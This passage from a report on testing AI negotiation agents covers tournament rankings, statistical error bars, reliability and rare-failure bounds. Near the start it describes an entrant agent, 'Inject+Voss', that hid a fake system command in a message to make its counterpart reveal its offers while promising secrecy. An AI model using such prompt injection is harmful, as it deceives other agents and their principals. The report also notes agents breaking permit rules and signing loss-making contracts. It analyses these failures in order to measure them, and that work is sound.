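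The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before negotiating. "Inject+Voss" used *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions to another AI in an ordinary message. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system command to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for ratings from its counterparts.

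The measures overlap more than they appear to. In the table exercise, counterpart ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.06 across all negotiations but only 0.11 among completed deals, so they mostly reflected whether there was a deal. The value created in employment deals also barely varied. An agent that closed more deals therefore scored better on several measures, and warm agents' consistent advantage largely reflects one result, that they avoided impasses more often.

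Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in what agents gained from individual negotiations. The entrants also wrote their own prompts, and the warm prompts may have been better in other ways. A researcher could test the effect of warmth by adding or removing only the friendly language in the same prompts.

### How far the ranking depends on who entered

The organisers found that the top places in the rankings were stable after about 200 negotiations per agent. Each agent had 392 in every exercise, so luck probably had little effect on those places. But the organisers tested this with the same entrants throughout, so the result doesn't show how the agents would have ranked against different ones.

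The ruthless agent lost because its counterparts were willing to walk away. In the hard/soft example, a hard agent loses when many others are also hard but wins when most of the field gives in. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A small supplier with one big customer might be in that position.

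The results of "Inject+Voss" depended even more on its opponents, which all ran on a model vulnerable to its attack. People would probably refuse to list their best and final offer, and so would an agent whose designer had prepared for the attack.

Using a single model also limits how far the findings on style generalize. GPT-4o-mini had by far the lowest surplus share of the models in TERMS-Bench, and advice that helps it may not help a stronger model. In Project Deal, where the agents ran on Claude models, telling them to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

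The pool of competing agents even changed during the competition. The 157 people who entered both rounds wrote prompts that were, on average, less warm and more dominant after the first results came out. A smaller share of negotiations also ended in a deal in the chair exercise than in the table exercise. Tougher counterparts could explain this, but so could differences between the exercises.

Anyone with the full table of pairings can test how much the ranking depends on which agents entered. They could drop half the agents at random, rank the rest, and repeat this a thousand times. They could also re-rank the agents with more weight on results against dominant opponents. If "NegoMate" stayed near the top in nearly all of these rankings, a buyer could trust its win more. The organisers' main analysis estimated one average effect of warmth for the whole field, so it can't show whether warmth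 works better against some opponents than others.

### Rankings that go round in circles

Sometimes no ranking of the agents fits the results. Suppose agent A opens with an extreme price and then concedes steadily. Agent B splits the difference with any opening price it hears, but makes a firm demand if it hears none. Agent C says nothing until the last round and then accepts whatever is on offer. A would then do better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

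A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A gets 0.7 of the surplus from B, because B splits the difference with A's extreme price. B gets 0.7 from C, which names no price and eventually accepts B's demand. C gets 0.7 from A, which keeps conceding while C waits.

The *Elo* system, which comes from chess, gives each player one rating. For players with ratings R_A and R_B, it predicts that A's chance of winning is

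1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Elo system raises the winner's rating after each game and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was a surprise. A tester can apply it to negotiations by counting the side with the larger share as the winner. But Elo can fail when agents beat each other in a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and they all meet equally often, they end up with about the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance for each side in every match, even though the winner is certain.

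Adding copies makes the ratings worse. Suppose the field has one A, one B and eight identical copies of C. Every pair plays equally often, and the copies of C draw with each other. B beats all eight copies of C and loses only to A, so its rating settles about 680 points above A's. Elo then gives A a 2% chance of beating B, although A always wins.

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* in 2018 to deal with both cycles and copies. The method finds a mix of agents that no agent can beat on average and scores every agent against that mix. If several mixes qualify, it uses the most even one. Here the mix is one third A, one third B and one third C. Each agent averages 0.5 against it, so the three tie, which fits a cycle where no agent is best. With eight copies of C, the copies split C's third, so the scores stay the same.

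Both methods have a serious flaw for negotiation because they count only which agent did better, while a principal wants a good deal and gains nothing if the counterpart does worse. A hard agent always beats a soft one, and two hard agents draw because both get nothing. Elo and Nash averaging would therefore rank the hard agent first in any mixed field, even one that is 80% hard agents, where hard agents average 0.14 and soft agents average 0.34.

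Michael Wellman and colleagues developed *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which records each side's gain separately. The researcher simulates every pairing of agents, puts the average gains in a table, and treats the choice of agent as a game between principals. The researcher then looks for an *equilibrium*, a mix of agents in which no principal would gain by switching to another.

In the hard/soft example, the equilibrium is 60% soft agents. If 70% were soft, hard agents would average 0.49 and soft ones 0.44, so some principals would switch to hard agents. If only 50% were soft, soft agents would average 0.40 and hard ones 0.35, so some principals would switch to soft ones. At 60%, both average 0.42, which is less than the 0.50 everyone would get if all agents were soft.

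The researcher can then test a new agent against that mix. If it gets 0.6 from soft agents and 0.25 from hard ones, its average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.46, so principals would have a reason to adopt it. If they did, the mix would change, and the researcher would have to recalculate the equilibrium.

This analysis can help predict which strategies AI agents in a market might end up using. It assumes that principals know how the agents perform and switch to better ones, and it covers only the strategies that someone has simulated. A firm that already knows its suppliers can skip the equilibrium and weight the results by its own mix of suppliers.

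### What each side knows

Results can also change when the same agents know different things. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models in three types of market, mostly pairing each model with copies of itself. They kept the goods, instructions and rules the same and varied only what the agents knew about one another.

One of the markets was an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer named one price and each seller named one, with no chance to revise it. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Under *coarse* information, agents knew the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs. Under *full* information, they knew the exact figures. These are the gains achieved by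 five of the models, as a share of the maximum:

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 ranked last of the five under coarse information and first under full information, though it led GPT-5.1 by only one point. The auctions still matched the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer met the sellers' asking prices. For example, a seller with a limit of $60 might learn that the buyer would pay $100 and ask for $90, while the buyer learns the seller's limit and bids $70. They don't trade, though both would have gained at any price between $60 and $100.

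More information sometimes helped. When two agents swapped two kinds of goods, exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's total gains from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%. With ten kinds of goods, where good trades are harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol.

Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller bargain over one price. Here, coarse information meant knowing only whether a deal was possible. With two messages, one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses. Going from coarse to full information raised the seller's share in GPT-5.1's deals from 68.8% to 97.3% when the seller made the offer, and cut it from 27.4% to 0.4% when the buyer did. A tester who had GPT-5.1 make every offer would therefore have overestimated how well it negotiates.

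Claude Sonnet 5 also made more bad decisions when it knew less about the other side's limit. It tried to accept a losing price in 8.9% of negotiations with no information, 5.6% with coarse information, and none with full information.

The effect of information also depended on the partner. The researchers paired four different models with one another and scored each deal as

4 × buyer's share × seller's share

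which equals 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a 90/10 split, with an impasse counted as zero. When the surplus was large, full information raised the average score by 8.8 points out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 5 with Grok 4.3, but lowered it by 25.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.1. All three pairs that included GPT-5.1 did worse with full information, and all three without it did better. When the surplus was small, every pair did better.

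These scores measure how well the two sides did together, so they don't show which agent a buyer should choose. The published intervals account for variation between markets but not between repeated runs of the same market. With only 30 auction markets, a gap of a point or two between models means little, but a fall of 30 points is hard to attribute to chance.

A tester should give each side the information it would have in real use, and report what information each side had. If real suppliers can look up what a firm paid last year, the simulated suppliers need those prices too.

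## Combining many results into a comparison

After the negotiations, the tester has to use the scores to decide whether agent A is better than agent B for a particular use. Comparing their average scores isn't enough, because the higher average may be due to luck, and even an agent with a truly higher average can do worse on the purchases its principal cares about most.

### A gap of 62 points

In ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results*, the leading program, ChangAgent, averages 5,154 and the runner-up, AgentNexus_2.0, averages 5,092. Their standard deviations are 2,077 and 2,012, and each has 1,280 negotiations. (These are leaderboard results. ANAC archives the final results of the 2026 competition separately.)

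Under the scoring rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), an agent earns up to one point for its terms, equal to its gain over walking away divided by the largest gain it could have made. The two agents also split a second point according to which of them guessed the other's preferences better, because that year's challenge was to mislead the opponent. The table appears to count each point as 5,000.

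If all the negotiations were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(2,077²/1,280 + 2,012²/1,280) ≈ 81

The gap of 62 is therefore about 0.8 of its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from −96 to 220. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, each agent would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2,077² + 2,012²) / 62² ≈ 17,000 negotiations

which is about 13 times as many as it had.

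### Standard errors that respect groups

The 1,280 results aren't independent. ANAC (2026) lists only eight scenarios for this tournament, so each agent has about 160 results per scenario. If one scenario suits ChangAgent, many of its results in that scenario will be higher together.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for grouped results. For each group, the tester adds up how far its results lie from the overall mean, keeping the plus and minus signs. With n results in total, the grouped standard error is then

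√(sum over groups of (total deviation in the group)²) / n

Deviations mostly cancel when the results in a group are unrelated, but they add up when the results rise and fall together, which increases the standard error. Miller calculated this grouped standard error for three tests of language models. On one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times the ordinary standard error. On another, it was only 10% larger, so the size of the correction can't be guessed in advance.

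In a matched comparison, the tester applies the formula to the differences between the two agents' scores. ANAC's table doesn't break the scores down by scenario, but the same versions of both agents entered five tournaments, and each tournament can serve as one group:

| Tournament | ChangAgent | AgentNexus_2.0 | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19144 | 4,644 | 4,711 | −67 |
| 19154 | 5,139 | 5,113 | 26 |
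| 19164 | 5,177 | 5,383 | −206 |
| 19175 | 5,234 | 5,186 | 49 |
| 19190 | 5,154 | 5,092 | 62 |

ChangAgent came out ahead three times out of five, but the average gap is 27 points in AgentNexus's favour. The five gaps have a standard deviation of 112, so the standard error of their average is 112/√5 = 50. With only five groups, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors each way, from 166 points in AgentNexus's favour to 112 in ChangAgent's. These tables therefore don't show which agent is better. If some tournaments reused the same scenarios, the evidence is even weaker.

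### Resampling whole scenarios

The *bootstrap* is another way to get an interval. It treats the tested scenarios as a stand-in for the population. Suppose the tester ran both agents on 200 scenarios. A computer draws 200 scenarios at random from that list, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of both agents' negotiations from each drawn scenario and recalculates the difference between the agents. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

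The computer has to resample whole scenarios, because resampling single negotiations would treat repetitions of a scenario as new scenarios. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test with 480 tasks and eight attempts at each, resamples by task for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases. It cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

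Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, since the formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities with no simple formula, such as total gain divided by total surplus. But it tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. For the five tournament gaps, it gives an interval of about −125 to 50, a little over 60% as wide as the one above.

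### Picking the top of a noisy table

ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results* has 24 negotiations per agent and standard deviations of around 4,000 or more. The leader, Closerv22, is 104 points ahead of NegotiatorX, but the standard error of that gap is about 1,180. Detecting a gap that small would take about 24,000 negotiations per agent.

The same version of NegotiatorX appears in nine tournaments of this size. Its average ranged from 4,292 to 6,187, and its rank ranged from first to eleventh. The nine averages have a standard deviation of about 700. Luck alone would produce about 860, so it is enough to explain the variation. Seven different agents finished first in the nine tournaments, although the field also changed between tournaments.

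Luck matters more at the top of a table than in the middle. If 23 equally good agents had independent results this noisy, the top scorer would typically finish about 1,700 points above the average. Closerv22 finished about 1,160 points above the average of the 23 agents listed. The agent hagent led one tournament with 5,810 points, then came 13th and 19th in the next two. Someone choosing an agent from such a table should therefore retest the top few on new scenarios and estimate how good they are from the new results alone.

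A table of 40 agents contains 780 pairs. If all the agents were equally good, about 39 of those pairs would still differ significantly at the usual 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. A firm that compares seven candidates with its current agent would then require a gap of about 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.96.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits one statistical model to all the scores. This method estimates all the differences between language models at once and accounts for the fact that they answered the same questions. In his data, six language models answered 1,497 questions on 14 subjects. He concludes that claims about their ranking need both matched questions and a correction for the number of comparisons.

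### The reliability of an average

Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, measured how far repeated runs of the same agent differ. Each of 15 models ran a simulated import-export shop for 30 days, starting with $80,000. It chose products, haggled with suppliers and bulk buyers, set prices and applied for permits. The score was the shop's final net worth, so it reflects much more than bargaining. Every model had ten runs in the same simulated market. These are five of them:

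| Model | Mean final net worth | Standard deviation | Runs ending with at least $80,000 | Average fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 9 of 10 | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 10 of 10 | Under $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 10 of 10 | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 10 of 10 | $0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 0 of 10 | $51,750 |

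Differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in the 150 scores, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2%. Part of the 64.8% is luck, because a model's average over ten runs can differ from its long-run average. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between models account for 62.6% of the variation in single-run scores. This fraction is the *reliability* of one run, r.

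Averaging k runs divides the variation due to luck by k, so the reliability of the average is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, r = 0.626 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Reliability, r = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The reliability is also the expected correlation between two separate sets of averages. Pan and colleagues checked this by repeatedly splitting each model's ten runs in half and ranking the models on each half. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.90, close to the 0.89 in the table.

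The figure of 0.94 depends on which models are compared, so it doesn't settle the ranking. These 15 differ by a factor of nine in mean net worth, which makes most of them easy to tell apart. The top three differ by less than chance would typically produce, so the estimated reliability of a ranking among just those three is zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about 0.8 standard errors, almost the same as ChangAgent's lead over AgentNexus. The top three are more clearly ahead of the other 12, since the same three models led both halves in 98.7% of the splits.

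Reliability also depends on what the tester is ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates it separately for models and for models combined with the software around them, and gets different values. A firm that will use a model with its surrounding software needs the second estimate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same kind of statistic to tasks instead of models. A high value then means that some tasks are consistently harder than others for one agent. It doesn't show that the test can distinguish between two agents.

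All 150 runs took place in one simulated market, so they repeat a single scenario. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking could differ in other markets, and that testing this would require running the models in several.

### Tasks within domains

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats results as three nested levels, with domains such as retail or banking, tasks within a domain, and repeated attempts at a task. When only tasks and attempts are included, its formula for the standard error is the calculation behind the design effect. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the formula gives a standard error of 0.073, while treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gives 0.025.

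They point out that much of the mathematics is long established. What the framework adds for someone measuring an agent is that the same step can be repeated at every level. Suppose a firm tests five kinds of goods, with 20 scenarios for each and ten repetitions of each scenario. Let the variance of the surplus share be 0.01 between kinds of goods, 0.02 between scenarios of one kind and 0.03 between repetitions. Dividing each variance by the number of kinds, scenarios or negotiations tested, and adding the results, gives the variance of the average:

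0.01/5 + 0.02/100 + 0.03/1,000 = 0.00223

and the standard error is 0.047. Nine tenths of the variance comes from having only five kinds of goods. If the firm buys only those five kinds, in equal numbers, the first term disappears and the standard error falls to 0.015. Treating all 1,000 negotiations as independent would give 0.008, which is too small in both cases.

The framework also provides exact standard errors for pass^k. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task, its true pass^5 is 0.33. An estimate from 20 attempts has a standard error of 0.19, so a single task's result is very rough, but an average over many tasks can still be useful.

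### Equal averages, different worst cases

Suppose two agents each buy 100 desks. Agent A gains $10 on ten of them, $20 on 80 and $30 on ten. Agent B loses $110 on one desk because it misread a price, then gains $10 on nine, $21.50 on 80 and $30 on ten. Both average $20 per desk.

To look at the bad results, the tester sorts them from worst to best, as x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. The *quantile* at q is the result a fraction q of the way up the list:

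quantile at q = result number q × n, rounded up

The average of the worst fraction q, which in finance goes by the name *expected shortfall*, is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ) / m, where m = q × n

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $20 | $20 |
| Quantile at 10% | $10 | $10 |
| Average of the worst tenth | $10 | −$2 |

The quantile doesn't reflect the bad purchase because it depends only on the tenth-worst result, not on how bad the nine below it are. The average of the worst tenth includes all ten.

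Both kinds of measure can change the order in ANAC's tournament:

| Rank by mean | Agent | Mean | Median | Quantile at 25% | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChangAgent | 5,154 | 5,478 | 2,620 | 0 |
| 5 | AdaptiveBathNegotiator | 4,865 | 4,976 | 3,372 | 0 |
| 36 | Agent360 | 3,413 | 4,140 | 2,708 | −18,800 |

AdaptiveBathNegotiator has the highest 25% quantile of all the agents listed, as it did in two of the other four tournaments. Someone who wants to avoid poor deals might reasonably prefer it to the leader. Agent360 has the seventh-highest median and a better 25% quantile than ChangAgent, but it finished 36th. It must sometimes have accepted terms far worse than walking away, and those few results lowered its mean but don't show in its quartiles.

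Measures of the worst results need a lot of data because they use only a small part of it. Business Arena ran each model ten times, so the worst tenth is a single run. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost money in one run and Claude Fable 5 in none, but that difference is far too small to show that Gemini is riskier. With 1,000 scenarios, the worst tenth contains 100 results, and the tester can bootstrap a confidence interval for their average. That average still misses failures too rare to appear in the sample.

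### Counting deals or counting dollars

The agent that ranks first can depend on whether we average each agent's share of the surplus across negotiations or divide its total gain by the total surplus. Suppose a firm makes 95 small purchases with a surplus of $40 each and five large ones with a surplus of $4,000 each. Agent A secures 60% of the surplus on small purchases and 40% on large ones, while Agent B secures 50% on both. Agent A has the higher average share, 59% to 50%, but Agent B secures more of the total surplus, 50% to about 43%.

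| Weighting | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Every negotiation counts equally | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Every dollar of surplus counts equally | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Agent A's principal would gain $10,280 and Agent B's would gain $11,900. Weighting the results by dollars is right if the firm pays for all the purchases. If each purchase is for a different customer of a shopping service, counting negotiations equally shows how the typical customer does.

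Weighting by money makes the result less precise, because a few negotiations determine most of it. With weights w and equally variable surplus shares, the sample is worth about

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

equally weighted negotiations. Here that is 23,800² / 80,152,000, or about seven. The firm should therefore test many more large purchases than their share of its orders would suggest, and then weight the results back.

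### A better average with some principals worse off

Suppose a shopping service has 900 customers who write to their agents in English and 100 who write in Gujarati. An update raises the average surplus share from 0.50 to 0.54 for the first group and lowers it from 0.48 to 0.40 for the second. The overall average rises from 0.498 to 0.526, so reporting only this figure would make the update look like an improvement for everyone.

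Milletarì and Kundu found a pattern like this on Thinkingbox-Bench, the test of simulated office work, when they compared a Qwen model before and after extra training. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five domains. But the model did better on 291 of the 507 tasks, worse on 126 and the same on 90.

Some of those 126 declines were probably due to chance, since each task had a limited number of attempts. Only 164 of the changes, up or down, were large enough for their 95% intervals to exclude zero, and about 25 would do so by chance if nothing had changed. A tester who checks dozens of customer groups will also find some that seem worse off by chance. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing the important groups before the test, giving each a large enough sample, and running new negotiations for any group whose result looks bad.

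### When the case mix reverses the order

When two agents have faced different mixes of cases, the one that does better on every kind of case can still have the lower average. Suppose two firms use different agents, and the tester has only their records:

| Sellers | Agent A: deals closed | Agent B: deals closed |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing | 180 of 200 (90%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Tough | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
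| All | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

Agent A does better with both kinds of seller but has the lower overall rate, because it mostly met tough ones. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. The tester can remove it by giving both agents the same mix of sellers. With equal numbers of easygoing and tough sellers, Agent A would close 70% of deals and Agent B 62.5%. Someone choosing between the agents would use the mix they expect to face.

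Adjusting for the mix is right only if the groups were fixed before the agent did anything. Suppose "tough" instead meant "became angry during the negotiation". An agent that angered most of its counterparts would then have many negotiations in the tough group, and giving both agents the same share of angry counterparts would hide the harm it did. It is usually safe to adjust for the size of the order, the seller's type and the language, but not for the number of rounds or the mood at the end.

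The groups also have to capture the relevant difference. If Agent A's easygoing sellers were more generous than Agent B's, the adjusted rates would still be unfair to Agent B. Project Deal's regressions had the same problem with goods of different value. Running both agents on the same scenarios avoids these problems, so a planned test is better evidence than two separate records.

### One total or several minimum requirements

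An agent may do well on one measure, such as price, and poorly on another, such as following instructions. A *weighted total* adds the measures into one score. ANAC's score, for example, adds points for the terms of the deal to a share of a point for misleading the opponent. An agent that earns 0.45 for terms and 0.70 for misleading gets 1.15, ahead of one that earns 0.60 and 0.50 for a total of 1.10. A principal who cares only about the terms would prefer the second agent, but the published tables give only the total.

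The alternative is to set *minimum requirements* and reject any agent that misses one, however well it does otherwise. APEX-Agents counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every criterion, on the grounds that a task missing something essential isn't finished. It also reports the average percentage of criteria met, which shows partial progress.

Business Arena counts rule-breaking as a financial loss. A shop that sells without a permit pays at least $500 the first time, rising to at least $2,500 from the fifth violation on. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fines averaged $2,900, about 1.5% of its final net worth, so it still finished first. A firm that ruled out any unlicensed sale would reject Gemini, and of the 15 models only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no fines. Obeying the rules didn't prevent high profits. The best of the strategies that Pan and colleagues designed by hand never trade without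 the required permits, and the top one earned $436,195, more than twice Gemini's average.

The argument for a weighted total is that most qualities can be traded against one another. A strict 1% limit on breaches prevents such trade-offs. An agent with a breach rate of 0.99% passes and one with a rate of 1.01% fails, even if the second earns its principal twice as much. A good agent can also fail by chance when it has to meet several requirements. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent requirements, it has only a 77% chance of passing all five.

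The case for minimum requirements is that lower prices can't make up for some failures. Savings on desks, for example, don't excuse an illegal contract. It's also easy to choose weights badly, or in a way that makes a favoured agent win, and readers can't tell from a single total whether this has happened.

Expressing a weight in dollars makes it easier to judge. Suppose a firm runs two agents on the same 1,000 scenarios, each with a surplus of $40:

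| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus share | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Negotiations with a breach of instructions | 30 (3.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |

Agent A gains $2.80 more than Agent B per negotiation but also has 0.028 more breaches per negotiation. The two are equally good if each breach costs the firm $100 (2.80/0.028), not counting any overspending already included in the surplus share. Agent A is better by $1.40 per negotiation if each breach costs $50, and Agent B is better by $2.80 if each costs $200.

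If the firm can't put a price on a breach, it can set a 1% limit on the breach rate and choose the agent with the highest gain among those that meet it. The whole confidence interval should fall below the limit, because an agent can have a low observed rate by luck. Agent B's interval ends at about 0.7% and Agent A's begins at about 2%, so only Agent B passes. This firm should choose Agent B for buying goods like those in the test. A firm that makes the same purchases but has no such limit and loses $50 per breach should choose Agent A.

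## Estimating rare failures and failures shared by many copies

The choice between the last two agents depended on breach rates of 3.0% and 0.2%, which a test of 1,000 scenarios can tell apart. For some failures even 0.2% is too high, because it means 20 failures in 10,000 negotiations. If a failure is rarer than that, a test of 1,000 scenarios may show none, and the tester then has to work out how high the true rate could still be.

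### Failures that matter even when they are rare

Four kinds of failure deserve their own counts:

- **A deal worse than no deal.** The agent gets a desk for $90 but accepts a $30 delivery charge, when a shop down the road sells the same desk for $100.
- **A breach of the principal's limits.** The agent offers or signs something the principal ruled out, such as a price above $100 or a contract longer than a year.
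- **A disclosed secret.** The agent tells the seller how high the buyer would go, or that the buyer's current supplier is closing.
- **A false promise.** To get a discount, the agent commits the principal to buying 500 more desks next year, which the principal never intended.

A program can usually find the first two by comparing the terms with the principal's limits and alternatives. Secrets and promises appear in ordinary sentences, so a person or another model has to read the conversations to find them and will miss some.

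### What zero failures can prove

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each negotiation, and the negotiations are independent. The probability of no failures in n negotiations is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a 95% bound still allows is the one that makes this result 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

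p ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models made no false agreements in 600 negotiations where no deal was possible. The upper bound for each of those models is therefore 3/600, or 0.5%, so each could still make up to about 50 false agreements in 10,000 such negotiations.

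Zhang and colleagues report these results as 0.00% ± 0.00. The usual formula gives a margin of zero when there are no failures, because identical results have no spread. For Qwen3.6-Plus, which made one false agreement, they report 0.17% ± 0.33, so the interval ends at 0.5%, but the upper bound with one failure is about 4.7/n, or 0.8% here.

The 600 negotiations also cover six types of simulated counterpart, 100 for each. Zero failures in the 100 negotiations against the adversarial type rules out only failure rates above 3%.

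This table shows how many independent trials it takes to exclude a given failure rate with 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to exclude | Failures in 10,000 at that rate | Trials needed if none fail | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

An agent's true failure rate has to be well below the target for the agent to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05% comfortably meets a 0.1% target, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without failing. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

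The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the people reading the transcripts catch only 80% of disclosed secrets, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n). The bound also rises, from 0.1% to 2%, if the 3,000 trials are 150 scenarios run 20 times each and the outcome depends entirely on the scenario.

Even a correct bound applies only to the kind of negotiation tested. GPT-4o-mini was one of the 12 models with no false agreements, but 32.6% of the deals it closed in Zhang and colleagues' purchasing scenarios lost money.

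Near misses can reveal a weakness before it causes a loss. GLM-5.1 made no false agreements either, but it sometimes offered terms beyond its principal's limit when no deal was possible. The simulated counterpart turned those offers down, but a real seller who had miscalculated their costs might have accepted.

### Contracts that lose money

The supply-contract experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* measured how often models sign contracts that leave one side worse off. The buyer and seller agreed on a quantity and a total payment. The instructions told both to refuse any contract on which they expected to lose money. Nine models each bargained with copies of themselves and completed 2,136 deals in total:

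| Group | Models | Deals with an expected loss for either side |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19.2% |

The baseline average hides large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 36.2% and Qwen2.5-14B's was 20.0%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash's was only 2.9%. Only Gemini-2.5-Flash is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before answering. But the other two models are also older, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reasoning explains the lower rate.

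Most of the losses came from bad arithmetic. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. One buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units, believing this left a small profit, but its expected revenue was about $2,161. In the other 29 deals, the seller charged less than its costs. One seller sold 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

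The study concludes that written instructions are enough protection for the stronger models, but that weaker ones need a program to check the profit on every contract. The conclusion about the stronger models is based on zero failures in 720 deals, which is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.42%, or 42 loss-making contracts in 10,000.

In another part of the same study, flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, and three of the 1,440 deals lost money for one side. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three, which is 0.6% of the 480 deals in which it sold to another company's model. It had made no such deals in 240 negotiations with itself, but zero in 240 excludes only rates above 1.25%, so the two results are consistent. The 240 negotiations were too few to show the problem. A profit check costs very little to run, so a firm signing 10,000 contracts has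 good reason to use one even with strong models.

### Testing hard cases more often

Loss-making deals were more common when there was less profit to share. In the supply contracts, their rate was 9.0% when demand for the goods was low and 4.0% when it was high. When the retail price doubled, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 36.2% to 11.8%. A tester who knows which cases are hard can include more of them than would occur in real use, then weight the failure rates by how often each kind of case does occur, as with average scores.

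Suppose narrow-margin purchases make up 5% of a firm's orders, and the firm wants to know how often its agent pays more than the goods are worth. It runs 3,000 trials:

| Group | Share of real purchases | Trials | Failures | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 0.05 × 2% = 0.10% |
| All others | 95% | 2,000 | 0 | 0.95 × 0% = 0% |

The estimate is 0.10%, or ten failures in 10,000 purchases. A plain random sample of 3,000 purchases would include only about 150 with narrow margins, and the tester would expect to see three failures. If we count only the uncertainty from the narrow-margin group, the 95% interval is about 0.06% to 0.14%. A random sample would need about 20,000 purchases to be that precise.

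That comparison overstates the weighted sample's advantage because it treats the other 95% of purchases as safe. Zero failures in 2,000 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.15% in that group, which would add 0.14 percentage points to the overall rate and more than double it. A tester who moved even more trials to the hard cases would know the failure rate in those cases more precisely but would have weaker evidence about the rest.

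The weights can also be wrong. If narrow-margin purchases turn out to be 10% of orders, the estimate doubles. Testers can only choose cases they know to be hard. If the agent misreads prices quoted by the dozen and nobody thought of that, those failures will be in the "other" group, where one failure in 2,000 trials raises the estimate by almost 0.05 percentage points, compared with only 0.005 for one more failure in the narrow-margin group.

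### Extrapolating from the riskiest scenarios

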